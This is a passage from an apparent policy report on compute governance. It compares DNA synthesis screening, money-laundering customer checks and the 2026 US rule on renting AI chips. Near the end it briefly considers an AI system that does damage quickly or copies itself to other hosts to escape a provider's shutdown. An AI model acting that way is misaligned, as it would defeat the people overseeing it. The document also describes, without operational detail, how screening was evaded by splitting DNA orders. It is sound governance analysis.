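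Halving an activity also does not necessarily halve the harm. Vu and colleagues had no data on harassment outside the forum, and the most active members were disproportionately likely to stay. Spam is a more favourable case because each unsent message prevents a small harm, so a delay of a few weeks is useful in itself. With an AI agent that could do great damage in a single attack, the same delay would help only if somebody used the time to find its operator or repair the systems it was going to attack.

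## DNA manufacturers that screen their orders

Companies that make DNA to order have to judge a customer before any harm has occurred, much as an AI host does with a new account, whereas the internet companies that dropped McColo and Kiwi Farms acted after the harm was public. Some of the largest DNA manufacturers have followed a common screening protocol since 2009. But when researchers tested 38 manufacturers by ordering fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, 36 shipped them.

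### Why a manufacturer might refuse an order

Gene synthesis companies make DNA to order. A customer sends the genetic sequence they want, and the company builds the molecule and ships it. Laboratories use the service to develop vaccines and drugs, among other things. It is also dangerous, because the genomes of many harmful viruses are public and a skilled person can make live virus from some of them. IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* notes that scientists have already done this with the 1918 influenza strain, which killed about 50 million people.

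The problem drew wide attention in 2006, when a reporter for *The Guardian* ordered a piece of smallpox DNA to a London flat, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). Three years later, five manufacturers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Its members agree to screen orders for dangerous sequences and to check who the customers are. IGSC's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* (2009) put the founders' combined share of the world's gene synthesis capacity at about 80%.

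The consortium had 23 members by 2022. EBRC points out that a company must demonstrate its screening when it joins but doesn't have to pass another test afterwards. A later consortium statement, in SynBioBeta's *Bioeconomy Policy*, repeats the members' own estimate of 80%. If that estimate is right, about one order in five probably goes unscreened.

Counting companies gives a much lower figure. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. Others may screen without saying so. But researchers interviewed in 15 African countries described little or no screening by the companies they used, largely because few of those countries have clear rules on DNA synthesis.

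Perhaps a tenth of the suppliers make four-fifths of the DNA. That concentration offers little protection, because someone trying to make a virus needs very little DNA.

### The 1918 influenza test

Esvelt (2024), a biologist at MIT, described the test in testimony to the US Senate in July 2024 and said that the FBI had approved it. *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening* (Edison, Toner and Esvelt, 2026), published in January 2026, gives the full account but says only that law enforcement was aware of the test.

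The buyer used a pseudonym and gave the address of a non-profit with no laboratory. The researchers designed the orders so that any company following the US government's guidance at the time would have recognised them. That guidance advised companies to ask the customer's biosafety officer whether the research was legitimate. The researchers did not make the virus.

Only one of the 36 companies that shipped asked for evidence that a third party had authorised the work. It asked because it had noticed that the researchers had also ordered DNA for ricin, a poison, and it sent the influenza fragments without comment. Even if the two companies that did not ship refused on safety grounds, the refusal rate was about 5%, whereas the earlier table of refusal rates started at 95%.

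Membership of the consortium made little difference. Zakaria and colleagues report that 12 of the 13 members tested shipped their orders. By subtraction, 24 of the 25 other companies also shipped. The comparison is rough because the two groups received different orders.

The researchers ordered again from eight of the American non-members, this time without disguising the order. Their law-enforcement contacts had expected to finish speaking to every company several weeks before these orders. All eight companies shipped, and none verified the buyer's identity or reported the order to the authorities.

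Edison and colleagues also report that several consortium members responded that they had recognised the sequences and shipped them anyway, because each fragment was legal and harmless by itself. They could not see what the customer had bought from other companies. Several added that they could not ask for authorisation without losing customers to less cautious competitors.

The companies were right about the law. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* explains that the US controls on dangerous viruses extend only to whole genomes. The test therefore measures fairly well how often companies voluntarily refuse a suspicious order that they may lawfully fill. It doesn't show that 36 companies would sell a complete genome that the law prohibits, and it can't separate the companies that missed the sequences from those that noticed and said nothing. AI hosts, too, must often decide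 whether to refuse suspicious business that they may lawfully accept.

Edison and colleagues also did not test Chinese manufacturers, which they estimate have 40% of the world market. Some of these manufacturers screen their orders, or at least say they do. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) note that two major Chinese companies, BGI and Tsingke, belong to the consortium.

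### Why careful companies lose business

Screening requires a manufacturer to compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and to follow up on any match. The follow-up seems to be the greater burden. Free software can do the comparison with very few false alarms and almost no delay, according to Edison and colleagues. But when the software finds a match, somebody has to contact the customer, ask for evidence and hold the order until the evidence arrives. A customer with an honest purpose may buy from a company that doesn't ask instead.

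Zakaria and colleagues call this a free-rider problem. Hirshleifer expected little free-riding under the weakest-link rule, but the landowners in his example did not lose customers by building higher walls, as DNA manufacturers may by screening. IFP warns that screening will make up a larger share of the cost of each order as DNA synthesis gets cheaper, so the pressure to skip it may grow.

France provides some evidence that a legal duty leads more companies to screen their orders. In 2024 it became widely known that French law already covered certain fragments of dangerous pathogens' DNA. Edison and colleagues say that use of screening tools then rose markedly among companies serving French researchers, but they give no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. They also say that some of the companies that adopted the tools had earlier declined free ones. If the threat of prosecution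 led these companies to adopt the tools, price was not their main obstacle.

Many manufacturers would welcome a rule that also bound their competitors. In June 2026 the leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, alongside the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the main groups of signatories). The manufacturers' support is partly self-interested. Mehta and Hopkins caution that strict rules could entrench large companies, which can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones.

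### Making the buyer choose a careful supplier

The United States has tried to reverse the incentive through its research grants. In 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which directed funding agencies to require that grant recipients buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen. Under such a rule, a supplier that skips screening loses its federally funded customers, who may move to one that screens.

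The framework, like the proposed customer checks for cloud providers, came from the 2023 executive order that President Trump later revoked. Its first stage was due to start on 26 April 2025, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Nine days later, on 5 May, Trump signed a new order giving officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework.

They took 15 months longer than that. The replacement, issued on 5 November 2026, is stricter than the original in several ways. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the earlier system relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they complied. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now set standards and verify the screening services that suppliers use. Suppliers must also check customers' identities, report flagged orders and keep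 records for at least eight years.

*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports that buyers who violate the policy can lose their funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university. NIST will also test suppliers with trial orders, much as Esvelt's team did. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

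Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals may still buy DNA from any supplier, a gap mentioned in the title of NTI's article. An estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A supplier with both federally and privately funded customers may decide to screen them all, since it has already paid for the system, but one that sells only to private buyers has little reason to start. The people most likely to misuse DNA can also avoid the suppliers that the policy covers.

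The policy could nevertheless affect suppliers abroad, because those that want federally funded American customers will have to meet its standards. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers buy about 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA. They think requirements for the whole American market could plausibly reduce the risk from roughly half of all orders worldwide. The November policy covers only part of that market, so it must affect fewer orders.

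Uncertain funding or a future president could weaken the policy further. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford University, who calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST has secure funding for the work. A future president could also revise the policy without asking Congress, as Trump did with Biden's.

### What a refusal does to the next attempt

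Under the new policy, the verified screening services will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, so a refused customer may face investigation before finding a more willing supplier.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets goals for 2030 that more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers, and that 90% correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. For a rough calculation, suppose that exactly 80% screen and that each of those has a 90% chance of catching a dangerous order. A supplier chosen at random then catches it 72% of the time. If a buyer can try five suppliers without consequences, there is an 81% chance that at least one misses the order. If the first supplier to catch the order calls the police and they stop the buyer, the buyer has a 28% chance of getting the DNA first.

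That result depends on the buyer choosing a supplier at random. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want published policies to leave malicious buyers unsure which suppliers might let an order through. The American policy makes this harder, because the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers. Honest buyers need the list in order to follow the rules, but anyone can see which companies are missing from it. Some of those companies will screen orders anyway, so the list only partly helps a malicious buyer.

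### Where the laws stand

Most other governments have gone no further than guidance or proposals. The table summarises the position in late 2026 as Mehta and Hopkins, Edison and colleagues, and NTI describe it.

| Place | Measure | Whom it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Controls on certain DNA fragments | Suppliers serving French customers | In force |
| United States | November 2026 policy | Federally funded buyers | Full effect due October 2027 |
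| United States | Senate bill S. 3741 | All suppliers selling to American customers | Pending |
| European Union | Biotech Act | All businesses making or selling synthetic DNA in the EU | Proposed December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance | Suppliers and buyers, voluntarily | Published October 2024 |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Suppliers | Stalled |
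| China | No national screening policy | – | Some large companies screen voluntarily |

Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the American bill in January 2026. It would also require audits and tests with trial orders, according to AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. The House has its own bill, H.R. 10197. NTI wants Congress to merge the two and pass the result early in its next term, which begins in January 2027. The European proposal has larger penalties, with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

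If all these proposals became law, binding rules would cover much of the world market. Suppliers elsewhere could still sell to local buyers without screening, and no regulator would automatically see an order that a buyer had divided among several countries. Edison and colleagues propose a worldwide system to track such split orders, but they acknowledge that Chinese companies would have to take part.

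### How well the comparison fits AI

A DNA manufacturer has an advantage over a cloud provider because it must read the sequence to make the molecule, whereas the provider normally cannot inspect the model on its chips. Yet several companies in the influenza test recognised the order and shipped it anyway. Letting cloud providers see more of their customers' work would achieve little unless they also had a rule about what to refuse and some assurance that competitors would follow the same rule.

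The manufacturers' advantage may also be shrinking. Zakaria and colleagues cite studies in which AI tools designed proteins that kept their function but no longer resembled anything on the lists. Major suppliers have updated their software in response, and NIST is developing ways to judge sequences by what they do.

A DNA manufacturer cannot take back an order it has shipped, but an AI host supplies computing power hour by hour and can stop whenever it learns something new about the customer. Wrongly accepting a customer therefore matters less in hosting, unless the AI system does its damage quickly or copies itself elsewhere first.

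Benchtop synthesisers are the closest equivalent to privately owned AI chips. They make DNA in the buyer's laboratory, so the owner doesn't need a supplier to accept each order. The new American policy requires the machines to block any job that a verified screening service has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. It applies only to new machines. According to 王, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about the many already in laboratories, which manufacturers may offer to replace or buy back but don't have to.

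A similar lock on AI chips would be harder to design. A screening service can compare the sequence a synthesiser is about to make with a list of dangerous sequences, but the arithmetic a chip receives looks much the same for a harmless model as for a dangerous one. A lock could more easily check who owns the chip or where it is.

The buyer-side rule would transfer more easily. A government could require its agencies, contractors and grant recipients to rent AI chips only from hosts that check all their customers and report suspicious ones. Careful hosts would gain business, and the government would not need authority over every provider in the world. But governments probably buy a much smaller share of AI compute than of biological research, so a host could more easily do without government business.

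## Banks, company agents and customer checks

Proposals to check customers who rent AI chips borrow from banking. Heim and colleagues modeled their proposal for cloud providers on the rules against money laundering, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) draws on the same rules in its plan to halt dangerous AI training. Those rules are the largest attempt so far to make gatekeepers in nearly every country refuse the same customers, and governments almost everywhere have changed their laws as a result. But when researchers emailed company agents in 182 countries, they needed only about twelve attempts, on average, to be offered a company that nobody could trace to its owner.

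### Standards, inspections and two lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 governments created in 1989, sets the international standards against money laundering, the disguising of criminal money as legitimate. More than 180 countries have committed to these standards. Banks and some other businesses must find out who their customers are, check the riskier ones more closely and report suspicious transactions. Governments must also make sure the authorities can identify a company's beneficial owner, the person who really controls it. FATF cannot fine a bank, so its standards depend on national law for enforcement.

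Governments inspect one another through mutual evaluations. According to Lagarda and Verastegui's *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (2026), a team of about five experts, including specialists in law, finance and policing, spends around ten working days in the country under review. The team then drafts its report and the government responds, which takes at least 27 weeks, before FATF's members settle the final text at a plenary meeting. The latest round of evaluations, which began in late 2025, gives more weight to whether the rules work in practice.

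A country with serious shortcomings may go on one of two public lists, which FATF updates three times a year. Countries on the grey list have agreed to fix their problems by set dates. Those on the black list have made too little progress, and FATF asks other countries to treat them with extra caution or take countermeasures against them. In June, the grey list had 22 names, including Kenya, Vietnam and the British Virgin Islands (FATF, *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring*, 2026). Four came off in October, when FATF also warned Vietnam about slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, 2026). The black list consists of Iran, North Korea and Burma, and Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) sets out what FATF asks for in each case.

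### How a listing puts pressure on a government

A bank in a small country seldom has a branch in New York. To send and receive dollars it keeps an account with a larger bank, called a correspondent bank, which makes the payments on its behalf. A grey-listing works mainly through these accounts:

1. FATF publishes the list, and banks around the world update the country's risk rating in their compliance software.
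2. Correspondent banks ask the country's banks for more documents, lower their limits or close their accounts. Some leave because the extra checks cost more than the business is worth, a practice known as de-risking.
3. Companies in the listed country pay more to move money across borders, and less foreign capital comes in.
4. The government tightens its laws to get off the list.

The political scientist Julia Morse calls this market enforcement in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019). She argues that it works if investors trust the organisation that draws up the list and if the listed countries compete for capital. Banks and investors then withhold money from countries that break the rules, which gives those countries a reason to comply.

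National law can require much less than banks do. Under British rules that took effect on 30 June 2026, a listing automatically triggers extra checks only if the country is on the black list, according to HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026). British banks must judge for themselves the risk posed by customers in grey-listed countries.

*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) describes a dataset that scores the financial rules of 61 jurisdictions from 1990 to 2015. By 2015, even the worst scored better than most of the best had in 1990. Many people in the 1990s had expected countries to weaken their rules to compete for mobile capital. Instead, most of the potential holdouts tightened theirs, at least on paper. This is good evidence against the strongest version of the weakest-link objection, which assumes that competition will always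 produce a government willing to be lax.

Researchers disagree about how much of this the market brought about. In a conference draft, *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, Case Ruchala and Nance (2021) report results that cast doubt on the market explanation. Governments may also have reformed because of diplomatic pressure or embarrassment. This matters for AI because a list of careless countries could work through embarrassment even if nobody could cut their hosts off from anything.

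### How much capital a listed country loses

The effect of a listing is hard to measure, because a listed country may have other problems that frighten investors. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Kida and Paetzold (2021) tried to separate the effect of listing from the effects of those problems, using quarterly data from 2000 to 2017. Their main estimate covers 81 mostly emerging and developing countries, 28 of which FATF had grey-listed.

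Kida and Paetzold began with 2,842 candidate control variables, such as exchange rates, credit ratings and American interest rates, in various forms and combinations. They narrowed these down with lasso, a statistical method that drops variables that add little to a prediction. They ran it once to find predictors of capital inflows and again to find predictors of grey-listing. They then used an ordinary regression to estimate the effect of a listing, holding both sets of variables constant.

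They found that capital inflows fell by 7.6% of GDP around the time of a listing, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4.6% to 10.5%. Foreign direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans each fell by about 3–4% of GDP. The estimated fall in total inflows shrinks to 4.8% if they count only one quarter on each side of the announcement, and grows to 8.2% if they count a year. Listings make up only about 0.7% of the observations.

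Lagarda and Verastegui's newer estimate is much smaller. They studied 86 countries, 45 of which were grey-listed at some point, and estimated that listing reduced bank and capital inflows by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP. Earlier findings ranged from no consistent effect to Morse's 15–16% fall in bank inflows. A listing therefore probably reduces inflows, but the IMF figure looks like the high end of what a government should expect.

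After FATF removes a country from the list, only 40–70% of the lost inflows return, according to Lagarda and Verastegui. They suggest that this is because banks find it costly to rebuild correspondent relationships they have ended. The lasting loss makes the threat of listing more frightening, but it also penalizes governments for earlier failings after they have done what FATF asked.

Some of the missing money may have moved to unrecorded channels. Kida and Paetzold found that the gap in a country's balance of payments where unrecorded flows show up grew slightly at the time of listing, but far too little to explain the whole fall. Lagarda and Verastegui note that their data omit informal transfer systems and stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied to the value of ordinary money. They also stress that a fall in capital inflows doesn't show that criminals laundered less.

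### Twelve emails to an untraceable company

The best evidence on what customer checks achieve comes from researchers who posed as customers. In about 2011, for *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested agents who set up shell companies for other people. Shell companies have no real business but can hold bank accounts and property. Most are legal and harmless, but one that nobody can trace to its owner is one of the most useful tools for laundering money.

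The researchers invented 21 consultants, each of whom wanted to set up a company, pay less tax and keep their affairs confidential. They sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 agents in 182 countries and asked which identity documents each agent required. An agent passed by asking for a certified copy of a government-issued photo identity document. Of the agents who replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, including 22% who asked for none.

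Findley and colleagues summarised the results as the average number of agents a customer must approach to get an offer with no identity check, counting silence as a refusal. The last column below converts each average into the chance of getting at least one such offer from twenty agents picked at random.

| Location of agents | Approaches needed | Chance within 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Tax havens | 25.2 | 56% |
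| Developing countries | 12 | 82% |
| Rich countries | 7.8 | 94% |

Agents in Jersey, the Cayman Islands and the Bahamas never offered an untraceable company. Such a company was easier to buy from incorporation services in the United States than from those in any other country except Kenya. In a separate American sample, only 10 of 1,722 agents asked for certified identification. The later paper by Findley, Gullo and colleagues gives about 10 approaches for rich countries instead of 7.8, but the order stays the same.

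Agents paid little attention to risk. Some of the invented customers came from countries with a reputation for corruption and worked in government procurement, yet they got offers without identity checks as often as customers from places like Norway. Agents were warier of customers who resembled financiers of terrorism, and outside the American sample it took 18.5 approaches instead of 11.5 to get such an offer. Telling agents about the international rules made no difference, but mentioning the American tax authority cut the share of American agents offering a company without any documents from 11.1% to 7.6%.

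The researchers also tested whether agents would relax their checks for more money. When a customer offered to pay extra for confidentiality, the share of agents who asked for certified documents fell from 19% to 14%. But the share who offered their services without asking for any documents also fell slightly, a change that could be due to chance. These results only partly support the idea that a customer who offers enough money will find someone willing to skip the checks.

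About half the agents outside the American sample never answered. If they stayed silent because they were suspicious, the system works better than it appears from these figures. To test this, the researchers sent them a harmless message asking whether they were still in business. More than 90% ignored that too, so most had probably not been screening anyone.

When the team repeated the exercise in 2020 and 2021, 10% of approaches produced an offer without identification, compared with 8.7% the first time. The two groups of agents differed, so the small increase may not reflect a real change, but a decade of stricter rules had not brought a visible improvement. The researchers also asked banks around the world to open accounts for shell companies. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) report in *Banking bad?* that banks barely distinguished between high-risk and low-risk companies, and that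 the amount of money on offer made little difference either. The researchers think banks may be following routines instead of weighing risk against profit. A cloud company could easily treat its customer-check form as a routine too.

### Why small and poor countries are not the obvious weak link

The audit suggests that the weakest link is more likely to be a rich country than a small one with few officials and a need for foreign business. Poor countries did better than rich ones, so a shortage of money can't be the main reason agents skip the checks. Findley and colleagues conclude that rich countries could have enforced the rules but were unwilling to. Several countries that regulate company agents had near-perfect records, while the United States did not regulate them at all.

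Tax havens probably did well because other countries had pressed them to. In the dataset that Findley, Gullo and colleagues describe, rich countries tightened their own rules first and then pressed the offshore centres to follow. By 2015 most of those centres had stricter rules on paper than the countries that had pressed them. An island whose main industry is finance depends on its correspondent banks. Many of these banks are in the United States, and foreign banks need dollars too much to stop dealing with them.

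American policy has since moved further from the standard. In August 2026 the Treasury permanently exempted American companies from reporting their owners to the government, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). Pycraft's *FATF US evaluation 2026* (2026) reports that FATF's evaluation, based on a visit in March, rated US ownership transparency "Low" and put the country under enhanced follow-up. Enhanced follow-up means more frequent progress reports and is much milder than a place on the grey list.

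A campaign to control AI could easily make the same mistake by concentrating on small states. McColo, the spam host, was Californian, and some of the DNA suppliers that shipped fragments of the 1918 virus were American. A careless host in a rich country is also likely to have more chips than one in a poor country, so such a campaign could miss most of the computing capacity that willing hosts offer.

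### Costs, and what seizures can show

Critics of the system include people who have run it. Findley, Gullo and colleagues quote a FATF president who said that most banks and supervisors take a "tick-box approach", and an executive secretary who said that "everyone is doing badly". Money-laundering scandals have touched every member of the Wolfsberg Group, an association of major international banks.

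Authorities recover very little of the criminal money that passes through the financial system. In 2011 the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that they seize or freeze less than 1% of it, and probably about 0.2%. The policy researcher Ronald Pol later estimated that complying with the rules costs more than a hundred times what authorities recover. Both figures are rough because nobody can measure laundered money directly, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor for the system to look effective at recovering money. American regulators now want to reduce the burden of compliance. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) describes proposals to concentrate on high-risk customers and on serious failures by banks.

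Financial controls also harm honest people. When a bank closes its accounts with a whole country, it cuts off any launderers, but also importers and families who receive money from relatives abroad. Lagarda and Verastegui cite research linking grey-listing to lower development aid, and other work arguing that it can trap poor countries in a cycle of superficial reform. Customer checks for compute could similarly shut out a university in a listed country while letting through a criminal with a convincing front company.

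Defenders can reply that seizures are the wrong measure, because checks that keep most criminals away from banks leave little dirty money there to seize. *Global Shell Games*, by Findley and colleagues, similarly warns that totals of seizures and prosecutions give little idea of how many violations go unnoticed. But low seizures are equally consistent with checks that nobody fears. The audits can help to distinguish between these explanations, and they favour the critics, since having to send a dozen emails would hardly deter a criminal. The main exception is the greater caution shown towards apparent terrorist financiers.

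Criminals probably need fewer than a dozen emails, because they don't choose at random. Gao, Pacelli and Schneemeier (2022) found signs in American data that lax banks and criminal customers end up with each other. This helps inspectors, who can start with the banks that attract the worst customers.

### What cloud providers have no equivalent of

FATF can put pressure on a lax country because the country's banks need correspondent accounts at foreign banks. Without one, a bank can still hold local deposits, but it can't easily pay for its customers' imports. By contrast, an AI host that other hosts refuse to deal with can keep running workloads on its own chips.

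Network operators and payment firms can still put pressure on the host, but it may find another operator, as McColo briefly did, or take payment in cryptocurrency. The supply of new AI chips is the closest equivalent to correspondent banking, because few firms make them and every host wants more. Cutting off that supply works more slowly than closing a bank's correspondent account, which affects the bank the next time it tries to make a payment. A host that can't buy new chips keeps the ones it has and falls behind over several years, which may be long enough for someone who needs only sixteen chips.

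Suppliers would also have to know which hosts to exclude. FATF spends more than a year on each evaluation, using visiting experts and a common standard, but its ratings missed much of what the emails revealed. No organisation inspects how well each country's cloud companies check their customers. Governments could set up such a body, and placing trial orders from invented customers would be a cheap way to test its results. The scheme would have to include the United States, where the largest cloud companies and the leading chip designer are based, and which no other country could cut off.

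## The 2026 US rule on renting AI chips to Chinese companies

Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required a licence from anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre that rents large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, even if the data centre is in Malaysia and belongs to a Malaysian company. The rule uses American control over the supply of AI chips to make data centres around the world turn away the same customers. It is the closest real test so far of whether one shared rule can bind hundreds of data centre operators. A week after it took effect, companies that sell Nvidia's chips were reportedly refusing to supply any operator that would rent even part of the new capacity to a Chinese company. But the rule exempts small rentals, and it restricts customers by nationality rather than by what they run.

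### Chips that Chinese firms could rent but not buy

The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the controls a year later and kept the licence requirement for the whole country, as the National Law Review explained at the time. But a Chinese company could still rent chips that it could not lawfully import. It could, for example, open an account with a data centre in Singapore, send its code and data over the internet, and train a model there.

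This was legal because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, did not regard it as an export. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the law firm Wiley traces this position to a January 2009 opinion, in which the bureau concluded that export rules did not cover computing capacity provided through the cloud. The bureau confirmed this in 2014. So when the sales ban came, Chinese developers could lawfully move their work to hosts in other countries.

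In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have brought most of the world under one tiered licensing system for advanced chips and controlled the export of some model weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that chip and AI executives expected the rule to hold back development, while European officials feared losing access to chips. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

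That decision opened another gap, because it left unclear whether the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed licences to buy chips. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026), subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia may have received some of the best American chips for almost a year. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department said it would enforce the licence requirement for these subsidiaries. It did not make data centres stop using the chips they already had, and nobody has published a count of those chips.

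In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security had also relaxed its policy on direct sales. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to buyers in China. The seller must certify that the buyer runs strict know-your-customer checks and prevents unauthorised users from accessing the chips remotely. The application must also list remote users who are based, or whose parent companies are based, in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or four other places. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the number that go to American users.

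The Commerce Department had never managed to require cloud providers in general to check their customers. The January rule made these checks a condition of buying the chips, so it works only on buyers who want the chips enough to accept that condition.

### Who needs a licence now

The November rule deals with renting directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes its purpose as bringing remote access into line with the existing controls on shipping chips. The text of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence in four situations:

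- A supplier knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere abroad, that will provide a "significant volume" of compute to companies from China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.
- A data centre bought its chips for other customers and later starts serving such companies on that scale.
- A data centre was already serving them before the rule. It has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".
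- A supplier ships advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customers are. The bureau considers chips in these five countries unusually likely to end up somewhere they shouldn't.

A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore also counts. Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. Officials will judge applications to serve Chinese companies case by case, so some may succeed.

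The rule has two large exemptions. American-owned companies can receive chips in the five countries without a licence if the supplier files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The limit on serving Chinese companies does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a shop or social network shows each user.

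Under the rule, the Commerce Department will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may restrict imports from them or require licences for their chips. This resembles FATF's lists of countries with weak money-laundering controls, except that here one government decides which countries go on the list.

### How many chips the threshold allows

A "significant volume" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it works on. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit values, which gives it a TPP of about 16,000. The threshold is therefore about 750 H100s:

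12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750

The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same peak speed, so its limit is the same. Nvidia's newer B300 is three to four times as fast by this measure, so its limit is a little over 200 chips.

The licence threshold is strict for training but generous for running a finished model. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order. If one copy of a model needs sixteen H100s, a data centre can rent out enough chips to run 46 copies without a licence.

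Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds up the compute in "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. An operator therefore cannot avoid the limit simply by spreading chips over several buildings. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the machines that serve Chinese customers separate from the rest. But the rule counts each host's total separately, so a customer who rents 700 chips from each of ten unconnected companies appears to stay below the limit.

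### How American law follows a chip

A Malaysian company that rents machines in Malaysia to a Chinese customer would not normally need permission from the US government. The bureau claims authority over the rental because of the chips in the machines.

The foreign direct product rule extends American export law to certain goods made abroad with American technology. Most of Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, in factories that depend on American software and equipment, so the chips stay subject to American law wherever they go. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule keeps this provision in force worldwide for advanced chips.

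Export law also covers transfers within a foreign country, including a change in who uses an item or what it is used for. If a data centre in Johor stops serving a Malaysian bank and starts serving a large Chinese AI developer, the bureau treats the change as a transfer, even though the chips stay in place. The obligation falls on whoever has the chips at the time, even if they had no part in the original sale.

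Foreign products that contain only a small share of controlled American parts are usually exempt from these rules. The November rule removes that exemption where somebody in the supply chain knows of a forbidden use, so building the chips into a foreign server does not avoid the rules in such cases. Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller who ignores obvious signs can still be liable.

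Courts may limit some of this. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "significant but contestable". The bureau is taking public comments until January 2027 and could change the rule afterwards.

The rule applies to exports and transfers abroad, so it appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States. Wiley's lawyers conclude that the bureau has narrowed its old position on cloud computing without abandoning it. If that is right, a data centre in Virginia could still accept a Chinese customer that a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, must refuse.

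### What sellers and hosts did next

Nvidia had set its own limit before the government acted. In early November the *Financial Times* reported that the company wanted its cloud partners to sell at least 51% of their services to customers without links to China. ServerNews' *NVIDIA ограничила сотрудничество облачных провайдеров с Китаем* (2026) adds that Nvidia's sales teams passed on the demand orally, with nothing in writing. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* describes the limit as global.

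*Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) cites a CNBC report that, after the rule took effect, companies selling Nvidia's chips would not supply a neocloud that planned to rent any of the resulting capacity to Chinese companies. This goes much further than the law, which permits up to 750 H100s' worth without a licence. A seller can't easily tell whether a host will stay below that limit, so it is simpler to rule out all such rentals, especially when other buyers are waiting. Banks behaved similarly when they closed all their accounts in a grey-listed country instead of checking each customer.

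Nvidia also reportedly began asking neoclouds for the names of their customers, and how much capacity each one needs, before allocating any chips. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, attributes this to The Information, a technology news site. Nvidia also has commercial reasons to ask, since it wants scarce chips to go to data centres that are nearly ready. It can take chips back if construction runs late. But the lists could also reveal a customer who splits a large job among many hosts, which no single host would notice.

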